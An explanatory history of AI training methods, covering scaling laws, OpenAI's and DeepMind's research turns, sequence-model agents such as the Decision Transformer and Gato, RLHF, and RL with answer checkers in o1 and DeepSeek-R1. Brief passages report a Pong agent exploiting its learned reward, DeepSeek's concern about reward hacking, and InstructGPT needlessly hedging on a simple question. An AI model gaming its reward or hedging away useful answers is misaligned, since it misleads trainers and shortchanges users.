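The first GPT was a transformer that needed further training on labeled examples for each task. With GPT-2, OpenAI tried leaving out this step. It trained the model on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up, which was an easy way to find text that people thought worth reading. GPT-2 could translate a little French, although OpenAI had tried to remove all non-English text and only 10 MB of French remained. It was still bad at most tasks, and answered only 4% of the questions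 correctly in one test of factual knowledge.

Schulman told Manifold that GPT-2 had surprised him and probably everyone else, and had "increased our love of scaling things up". This is better evidence of what OpenAI thought at the time than anything its staff said after ChatGPT. Schulman wasn't working on language, and he still described his own goal as making reinforcement learning work with less experience.

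### Scaling laws

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published the results of training many transformers, the smallest with 768 parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion. When a model had enough text and training time, its loss (the average surprise per token, here in natural-log units) followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. Increasing N tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, a reduction of 16%. Similar formulas held for text and computation. Ten times as much text cut the loss by about 20%, and ten times as much computation, if used well, cut it by about 11%.

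The shape of a network hardly affected its loss. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A laboratory could therefore train a series of small models, draw a line through the results, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Such planning was much harder in deep reinforcement learning, where two runs of the same program could give very different scores.

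Kaplan and colleagues also used the formulas to work out how to divide extra computation between model size and training text. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text, because they had found that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces very large models such as GPT-3 to this recommendation.

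However, nobody knew what a model would be able to do at a given loss. GPT-3's results partly answered this question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that loss stayed close to the predicted line as computation grew by another factor of a hundred. On the factual test where GPT-2 had scored 4%, GPT-3 scored 14.6% with only an instruction and 29.9% with examples in the prompt. In-context learning, which had been weak in smaller models, improved especially fast with size.

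GPT-3 was much more general than the game agents mainly because of what it had learned from. Computing power alone doesn't explain the difference. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI Five, which played one video game, had used about 770. With less than five times that computation, GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and write simple code.

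GPT-3 was also an inefficient learner by human standards. It processed 300 billion tokens, or over 200 billion words. Someone reading 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly sixty 70-year lifetimes to read that much. Prediction succeeded because text was easy to obtain and covered almost everything, not because networks had become able to learn from little experience.

The GPT-3 team wrote in 2020 that scaling up prediction alone was "likely to hit limits", and that a useful assistant might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions. They listed fine-tuning with reinforcement learning as one possible remedy, so OpenAI had not abandoned the method, though it no longer saw it as the place to start.

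### The end of Dota and of the robots

OpenAI published its full account of OpenAI Five in December 2019 and did not start another competitive game project on that scale. In the public matches that April, players had exposed a weakness that more self-play would not easily fix. Schulman told Manifold that once players found a way to exploit the agent, it couldn't adapt. A person might notice the problem after one defeat, but the agent had learned from thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of hours of play, and one more game hardly changed it.

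OpenAI's work on the game Dota nevertheless helped convince the company that scale works, a belief it later applied to text. In *What could make AI conscious?*, a 2021 Gradient Dissent interview, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba recalled that before the project some colleagues had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end. They were surprised by how well existing methods worked with enough computing power.

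Zaremba also revealed in this interview that he had disbanded the robotics team he led. OpenAI told VentureBeat that it had made the decision in October 2020, a year after its robot hand solved a Rubik's cube. The hand had practiced for the equivalent of 13,000 years in simulation but still succeeded only 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the difficulty.

Zaremba said that when the team started, it had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data the robots generated themselves. He now believed that pretraining gives a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and that other techniques could follow it. Robotics had nothing like the web to pretrain on. Video might eventually serve that purpose, but it needed far more computation than text, and a robot would have to run the resulting large model in real time.

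The "100X" is an impression, since Zaremba gave no measurement and there is no agreed way to count a model's IQ points. His judgment is more credible because he had good reason to defend robotics. He still thought the team's approach was right for a robotics company, and said the decision had been hard. He said that if he were starting such a company, he would hire people to operate robots, record a million movements and train on them. He thought researchers were too excited about reinforcement learning and shied away from supervised learning.

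Financial considerations also favored language models. Schulman confirmed to Manifold that OpenAI had changed its legal structure in 2019 to pay for computing power and researchers. Its first investors could now earn up to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and later got an exclusive license to GPT-3. By 2021, over 300 apps used GPT-3, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. VentureBeat suggested that OpenAI might have closed its robotics team for commercial reasons, since robots are expensive and several well-known robotics companies had closed or been sold.

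Zaremba gave only scientific reasons, and OpenAI's statement added that reinforcement learning from human feedback had led to faster progress. The scientific and commercial explanations are hard to separate because the approach advancing fastest also had paying customers. A laboratory that believed just as firmly in robots would have found it harder to raise money.

### Irpan's forecast of August 2020

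Alex Irpan, who worked at Google, had written in 2018 that deep reinforcement learning didn't work yet. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), he revised his 2015 forecast for AGI, which he defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work.

| Chance that AGI exists | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 |
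| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

Irpan admitted that the exact years came from a gut feeling, but he gave reasons for moving them. He had expected progress to stall for lack of labeled data, because writing ten times as many labels takes more people, whereas building a model ten times larger doesn't take ten times as many. Rewards had the same problem, because somebody has to check that an agent isn't earning them in an unintended way. But GPT-3 had learned from web pages without anyone checking every sentence, and Irpan wrote that it looked as though messy data might be fine "at sufficient scale."

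He also raised his estimate of the share of progress toward AGI that would come from computing power, from 50% to 65%. That moved his forecast earlier because hardware improves with worldwide demand for chips, while new ideas depend on a much smaller group of researchers.

Irpan said reinforcement learning had improved a little faster than he expected, but unsupervised learning had improved much faster. He remained cautious about GPT-3 and thought its method might work less well outside language. He had changed his predicted dates for general AI before people began experimenting with GPT-3, though the model's results prompted him to write about the change.

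To test his doubts, Irpan imagined how AGI might arrive soon. Someone would build a very useful tool on a model at least as large as GPT-3, customers would pay for it, and the income would buy hardware for even larger models. He considered the scenario unlikely because so much had to go right, but the part about customers funding larger models is close to what happened after ChatGPT.

Irpan's prediction about agency looks worse. He wrote that GPT-3 had "no notion of intent or agency", and guessed that changing its training loss to add them would be "much, much more difficult than it sounds". Developers mostly avoided this problem by keeping next-word prediction for the first stage of training, then prompting the model and training it further to get agents. By 2026, such agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Irpan may have been right that the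 loss was hard to change, but this was a much smaller obstacle than he thought.

### DeepMind's slower turn

DeepMind objected on principle to starting with language. Its founding business plan called the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" influential but mistaken. Hassabis thought a machine had to act in the world, or at least a simulated one, to understand what words refer to.

He explained this to his biographer in conversations after ChatGPT came out. He used to think that someone who had read all of Wikipedia would know quite a lot, but probably not how heavy a glass feels or that it smashes when dropped. He also assumed that human behavior was almost infinitely varied, so no collection of text could cover much of it. He now calls language models "unreasonably effective" and says he misjudged both points. Language carries more knowledge of the physical world than he had thought,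 and the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet seem to cover most of what people do.

These are recollections, but the business plan confirms that he held the first view from the beginning. His explanation of what he missed is only partly convincing. He says language models learn about the world through feedback from testers, who have experienced it directly. But GPT-3 already contained a great deal of knowledge about the world before OpenAI used such feedback to turn its models into assistants. That knowledge more likely came from the people who wrote its training text.

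*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by an outsider, argued that DeepMind believed it had to find the right algorithms for each ability, roughly as if rebuilding a brain part by part, and would use scale only once it had a promising algorithm. According to the essay, Google's money allowed DeepMind to be patient, while OpenAI, a start-up with no such backer, bet that simple methods would work if they were large enough. The essay overstated DeepMind's lack of interest in scale, because the company was soon training a very large language model.

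DeepMind presented the language model Gopher in December 2021, a few months after publishing *Reward is enough*. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. It beat earlier language models on most of the tasks where DeepMind could compare them. The gains were largest in reading comprehension and factual knowledge, and smaller in mathematics and logic.

Three months later, DeepMind corrected OpenAI's advice on how to spend a computing budget. Its researchers had trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. For ten times the computation, that means about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used about as much computation as Gopher but divided it differently:

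| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but outperformed it on almost every task, including a broad exam-style test where it scored 67.5%, over seven points higher than Gopher. Most large models of the time had been trained on too little text. By early 2022, DeepMind was doing some of the best research on language models but had not turned it into a popular product.

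OpenAI did so that November with ChatGPT. Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). "This is wartime," Hassabis told his biographer a few months later. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain under his leadership, and that December it announced the first Gemini models. DeepMind, which had set out to build general agents in games, now had a language model as its main project.

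Gemini caught up, and in late 2025 Gemini 3 did well enough that OpenAI declared its own code red. Then Google fell behind again. Engineers at Google DeepMind told Nolan that the company had concentrated on protecting search and beating OpenAI at chat, and had neglected coding while its rivals developed agents that write software. As a result, the company that had once bet on agents was late to the kind people wanted to buy. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its planned release in June 2026 and was still unreleased in August.

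On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. In a memo to staff quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he said that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture.

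Koray Kavukcuoglu, who co-wrote the 2013 Atari paper, took over the daily work and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He told staff that his main task was to deliver the plans for Gemini. Oriol Vinyals, who led the work on AlphaStar, left to join a start-up founded by Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Some engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing its independence and that power was moving from London to California. Google disputed this and said the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research freedom.

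## Acting as prediction: agents built as sequence models

Language models also gave researchers a new way to build agents. A record of an agent's experience is a sequence of observations, actions and rewards, much as a text is a sequence of words. A network can therefore learn to predict the next action, as the transformer in Algorithm Distillation did. But a network trained on ordinary records would predict typical actions, so researchers needed a way to get good ones.

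### Rewards as commands

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019) proposed swapping the roles of actions and rewards. In upside-down reinforcement learning, the network receives a desired reward and a time limit and outputs an action, whereas in Q-learning it receives an action and estimates the return.

The training examples come from what the agent has already done. If the agent earned 7 points in 20 steps, the training program treats that result as the instruction the agent was given, and trains the network to repeat the first action the agent took. Every stretch of experience can serve as an example, so a single trial of 1,000 steps provides about half a million.

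Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated this with a tiny environment. In slightly simplified form, the agent starts in a room with two doors. The right door pays 1 and ends the episode. The left door pays 2 but leads to a second room, where the only exit costs 1. The agent should learn these responses:

| Room | Reward wanted | Steps | Door |
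|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | Left |
| First | 1 | 1 | Right |
| First | 1 | 2 | Left |
| Second | −1 | 1 | The only exit |

The agent improves by setting a reward target about equal to or slightly above what its best attempts have earned, trying to reach it, and training on the results. In a simulated moon landing, it did about as well as DQN but worse than an actor-critic method. When the researchers withheld all rewards until the end of each episode, the standard methods became unstable, slowed down or failed, while the upside-down agent kept much of its performance. It also earned low scores when given low targets, which shows that it was following the command and had not just learned one good policy.

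### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied a similar idea to the kind of network used in GPT. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out during training. Their method has four steps:

1. For every step in a record, add up the rewards from there to the end. This sum is the return-to-go, R.
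2. Write the record as a sequence: R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂ and so on, where s is the situation and a the action.
3. Train a transformer to predict each action from what comes before it.
4. To use the agent, set R₁ to the return you want. After each action, subtract the reward received and let the transformer predict the next action.

This needs no value function and no discount factor, and the training targets never move.

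Take the corridor of four cells again, but with a reward of −1 for every step until the agent enters D. The only record is one clumsy walk:

| Cell | A | B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return-to-go | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Action | Right | Left | Right | Right | Right |

An agent that simply imitates this walk turns left on half its visits to B and needs five steps on average. A Decision Transformer that starts in A with a target return of −3 goes right, because that was the recorded action in A with −3 to go. The step's reward of −1 leaves −2 to go in B, where the recorded action was again "right", and then −1 in C. The agent reaches D in three steps, the fewest possible, although the walk it learned from took five. Chen and colleagues got the same effect with random walks through a larger network of points.

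They also trained the agent on 1% of the records that a DQN agent had produced while learning Atari games. The table compares it with CQL, a strong temporal-difference method for learning from fixed records, and with plain imitation. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a professional player is 100.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
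| Q*bert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The Decision Transformer did best where rewards came late. In one task, the agent had to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty room, and open a door in the third. After training on 10,000 records of random behavior, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, while CQL, a temporal-difference method, succeeded 13.3% of the time. Temporal-difference learning has to pass the reward back one step at a time, whereas a transformer can link the door directly to the key.

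But imitating only the successful records worked just as well as the Decision Transformer, at 95.1%. Copying the best tenth of the data also matched it on average across a set of simulated robot tasks, so much of its success came from information about which records were good. The Decision Transformer had a clearer advantage on Atari, where data were scarce and it could also learn from bad games. Copying the best tenth of the Atari data scored only 28.5 in Breakout.

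### Planning with predictions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, which predicts situations and rewards as well as actions. The Decision Transformer, by contrast, does not predict what its actions will lead to. The Trajectory Transformer can use its predictions to plan with beam search, a method that language models use to find likely sentences. It generates several possible futures, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and extends them. Then it takes the first action of the best one and plans again.

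Its predictions for a simulated humanoid still looked realistic after 100 steps, while those of an older kind of model went wrong after a few dozen. But choosing one action could take several seconds, which is too slow to control most robots.

The two methods differed most in a set of mazes where a four-legged robot got a reward only at the goal and the records contained few complete routes. Suppose one record leads from A through a crossroads into a dead end, and another leads from B through the same crossroads to the goal. Temporal-difference learning gives the crossroads a high value because of the second record and passes some of that value back to A. A Decision Transformer prompted to reach the goal from A has no record of a route that does so. It averaged 11.8 in these mazes and scored zero in all but the smallest. The Trajectory Transformer scored 84.0, but only with a value function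 trained in the traditional way.

### When luck looks like skill

Asking for a high return is also less reliable when outcomes depend on chance, as in a lottery, because a high return may only mean that someone was lucky. In the corridor, which was predictable, whatever had worked once would work again.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, gave an example with three actions. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half. The third is also a gamble, but never pays exactly 1. Suppose the records contain 100 tries of each:

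| Action | Tries that returned 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe choice | 100 | 1 |
| Gamble | 50 | −2.5 |
| Other gamble | 0 | Negative |

An agent prompted for a return of 1 learns from the 150 tries that returned 1. A third of those were gambles, so it gambles a third of the time. The safe choice earns 1 and the gamble averages −2.5, so the agent earns ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. A method that compares average returns always makes the safe choice.

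Asking an agent for a higher return can lower the return it gets on average. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and wins 100 once in a thousand times. Everyone who ever gained 99 had bought a ticket, so an agent asked for a gain of 99 will always buy one and lose an average of 0.90 per ticket.

Paster and his co-authors proved that this kind of agent can reliably achieve a goal only if reaching it reveals nothing about how the random events turned out. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out how large the shortfall can be. On average, the agent misses the return it asked for by at most

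ε(1/α + 2)H²

where ε is the chance that the environment does something unusual at any step, α is the share of records with the requested return, and H is the number of steps. If nothing is random, ε is 0 and the agent gets what it asks for. If there is some randomness, the guarantee weakens as the requested return becomes rarer.

Even without randomness, the agent may need far too many records. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a predictable environment where learning the better first action takes around 10^(H/2) records, where H is the number of steps, or ten billion records for 20 steps. The agent learns from the total reward of each whole record, and a high total may be extremely rare even if each good step is common.

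*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, reports a similar result about his own method. Its example has two targets and two actions, and each action reaches its own target with a probability of, say, 60%. Among the attempts that reached a target, only 60% used the right action, so the agent learns to choose it only 60% of the time. It succeeds in 52% of attempts instead of 60%, and further rounds of training don't change this. In 2019, Schmidhuber had suggested using expected rewards as commands in random environments, which brings back much of traditional reinforcement learning.

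The usual tests had hidden the problem because Atari games and simulated robots are almost entirely predictable, unlike conversations and traffic. Paster and colleagues addressed this by grouping records so that the groups revealed as little as possible about luck, then telling the agent the average return of each group. This raised the score from about 0 to the maximum of 1 in the gambling example, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

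### Gato

DeepMind's most ambitious agent of this kind did not use desired returns. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) presented Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato used the same weights for every task, whereas MuZero had to be trained separately for each game.

Gato turned all its data into tokens. Words became text tokens, images became small square patches, button presses became whole numbers, and each force on a robot's joints became one of 1,024 levels. Gato then learned to predict the next token only when it was text or an action. Since different tasks can look alike, Gato usually received part of a successful demonstration as a prompt.

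Gato was trained on 604 tasks, 596 of which involved controlling something. It learned these by prediction rather than reinforcement learning, but it mostly imitated specialist agents that had learned through reinforcement learning. DeepMind found it effective to keep only episodes that reached at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score.

On over 450 tasks, Gato scored more than halfway from random play to the specialists' level. It reached at least the average human score in 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44, which suggests that Gato was too small for everything it had to learn. Reed and colleagues had limited its size so that it could control the robot arm in real time. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

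They also tested whether this broad training helped with new tasks. They held four tasks back, then trained a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each:

- Broad training helped with swinging up a pole on a cart and with a simulated assembly task. Training on text and images alone didn't help with the pole and made the assembly results worse.
- For collecting apples in a 3D world, training on other tasks in that world was already enough.
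- In Atari boxing, a network that started from random weights did better than any that had trained on other tasks.

Gato did better with the robot arm. In training, it had only stacked red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on those demonstrations. But Gato could hardly learn a new task from its prompt alone, because it could process only 1,024 tokens at a time and one image could take up more than a hundred.

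### Was it a step toward AGI?

Reed and colleagues concluded that scaling up the same basic approach could produce "a useful general-purpose agent". Nando de Freitas, a senior member of the team, went further on Twitter in May 2022, declaring that "the game is over". He said the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory and more kinds of data. Gary Marcus replied in an essay that scale alone would not lead to human-level intelligence.

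Gato was good evidence that one network can hold hundreds of very different skills, but much weaker evidence that those skills add up to general intelligence, because they helped with only some new tasks and Gato needed fresh demonstrations of each new task. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) similarly concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from learning its tasks together.

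De Freitas was right that scale would take AI much further, but most of that progress came through language models. Gato's approach was harder to scale because each new control task needed demonstrations from a skilled agent or a person.

### From Gato to robots that read

Researchers avoided part of this problem by starting with a network already trained on text and images. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) attributes the change to the amount of computing needed to train general agents from scratch. The resulting vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 represented these movements as text tokens, so a model trained on the web could produce them the same way it produces words.

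*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) adapted a multimodal language model to robots, games and computer screens. The agent rarely recovered well from its own mistakes after learning only from demonstrations, so the researchers added reinforcement learning. It then picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated rooms 83% of the time, more often than an agent trained by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's exact data.

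Google DeepMind now splits robot control between a model that interprets the scene and plans, and another that turns its instructions into movement. Raia Hadsell, who helped write the Gato paper, compared the two to a brain and a spine in a talk covered by Air Street Press' *The case for intelligence beyond language* (2026). She said that robotics remains hard and that the main challenge is learning efficiently. Collecting data by having people steer robots is expensive, so DeepMind also trains robots in worlds generated by models such as Genie.

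The latest version of the movement model appeared on November 10, 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) reported that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The robot took metal brackets from bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed them, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026). Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took. In laboratory tests on over 200 tasks, such as tying bows and transferring liquids, the model succeeded 30% to 100% more often than its predecessor, depending on the type of task. These results are progress, but still far from the household robot that OpenAI wanted in 2016.

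General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

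## Reinforcement learning returns as a second stage

The language models that now control robots and write software learned first from prediction and then from rewards. The first widely used method of rewarding them came from OpenAI and DeepMind's research on agents in games and simulators. The researchers wanted to train behavior that no program could score.

### Rewards from human comparisons

A person can recognize a good backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that scores one. Rating every attempt by hand isn't practical, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a second network to predict people's judgments and used its predictions as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

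Three processes ran side by side. The agent practiced with a standard algorithm, a person compared pairs of video clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and the second network, called the reward model, learned from these choices. It assumed that a person prefers clip 1 with probability

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. If the sums are 2 and 1, the model expects the person to pick clip 1 about 73% of the time. If the person picks clip 2, training lowers the first sum and raises the second.

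A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. On standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward. Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. People also had to keep making comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going endlessly.

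OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, which often continued a user's instruction instead of following it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the resulting model, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments, and training had three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
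2. They ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model wrote new answers, and PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, adjusted it to earn more reward.

A reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those people have ranked, so the third step includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the first. For a prompt x and an answer y, training raises the average of

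r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the model being trained gives the answer, π₀ is the probability from the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer scores 2.0, but its probability has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. With β at 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × log 100 = 0.92, which leaves 1.08. That is lower than the total for an answer that scores 1.5 and is no more likely than before. Training for the final version also continued next-word prediction, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

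The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the model also learned to hedge. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

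This was reinforcement learning in a very small environment. In each episode, the model received one prompt, wrote one answer and got a reward. Its answer did not affect any situation it would have to act in later. RLHF made GPT-3's knowledge much easier to use, and the same approach soon produced ChatGPT.

### Rewards from a checker

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer without a reward model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its model o1, released in September 2024, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI didn't publish the algorithm, but it reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with one attempt at each, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

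Four months later, DeepSeek published a method that produced similar results. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been through pretraining, and skipped the usual imitation of worked examples. They called the result R1-Zero. For each question, training went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning first.
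2. A program checked each final answer, or ran the code against tests, and gave a reward. There was also a reward for using the required format.
3. The program compared each answer's reward with the others in its group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training made the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely, with limits on how far the model could move.

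If 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, each right answer has an advantage A of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The group average replaces PPO's critic, which for a language model is usually another very large network.

When all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Pretraining makes this old exploration problem much less severe. The base model already solved 15.6% of AIME problems. On a question with that success rate, a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer 93% of the time. A network with random weights would almost never write even a readable answer.

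R1-Zero's AIME score rose to 77.9% during training, or 86.7% when it answered each question 16 times and gave the most common answer. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Nobody had rewarded these habits directly, but the base model's training text had included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

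It was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek started with imitation of thousands of readable examples, followed by reinforcement learning. It then used imitation again, on about 800,000 selected samples (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024), and finished with reinforcement learning on a mixture of checked and preference-based rewards.

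| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra stages helped most with general requests and hardly at all with competition mathematics. Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 updates, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. They considered reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks without a reliable checker, such as writing.

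### New abilities or old ones?

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without studying any human games, but R1-Zero may not be comparable, because a model that solves more problems after training may only have become more reliable at something it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is right.

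Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training improves one but ruins the other:

| | First problem | Second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does far better than the base model with one attempt but far worse with 256. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, since the base model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved on another test. Training a model on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

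*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes too far in concluding from evidence of this kind that pretraining sets a ceiling no later training can raise. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during reinforcement learning. Other problems became unsolvable at the same time, which hid the gain in the average. Still, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem is out of reach, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 in a row 77% of the time.

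The result may also depend on how long training lasts. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that a model first concentrates on answers that already work, which narrows what it can solve, and later begins to explore more widely.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If a base model gets each step of a five-step problem right 20% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 3,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves it 59% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but it almost never got all five right together. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts such combinations as new abilities. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning only brings out latent abilities could accept the same numbers without calling the result new.

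Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what reinforcement learning can add depends on the base model. If the model sometimes solves the whole problem, reinforcement learning can amplify that success. If it can do each part but rarely combines them, the obstacle is combining them. If it lacks one of the parts, it must learn that part first. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar view in its survey of the debate, and suggests that new behavior is most likely near the edge of what a model can already do.

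This is the most plausible reading of the evidence, though much of that evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks. Better evidence is hard to get from large models because, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out, researchers usually can't tell whether a behavior that appears after training was absent before, rare, or already in the pretraining data.

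### A growing share of the computation

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. DeepSeek reported about 147,000 GPU-hours for training R1-Zero and R1 on top of the base model, or 5% to 6% of the roughly 2.7 million it had used for pretraining. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart for its model Grok 4 that showed about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

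These three figures don't measure quite the same thing, and leading laboratories rarely publish the split between stages. But they show that the second stage can grow from a small correction into a major part of training. For Grok 4, reinforcement learning, which LeCun had called the cherry on the cake, used about as much computation as the first stage. The reward still supplied little information. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, close to the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, and a right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per answer.

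### Training environments return

Laboratories can train a model in mathematics using single questions with checkable answers, but to train an agent that uses a computer, they again need environments. A typical programming environment contains a copy of a real software project from just before someone fixed a bug. The agent reads the bug report, searches the files, edits the code and runs commands, and it earns a reward if the project's tests pass at the end. In a desktop or browser environment, the agent receives screenshots and sends clicks and key presses, and a script checks whether it has completed the task, such as changing the right cell in a spreadsheet.

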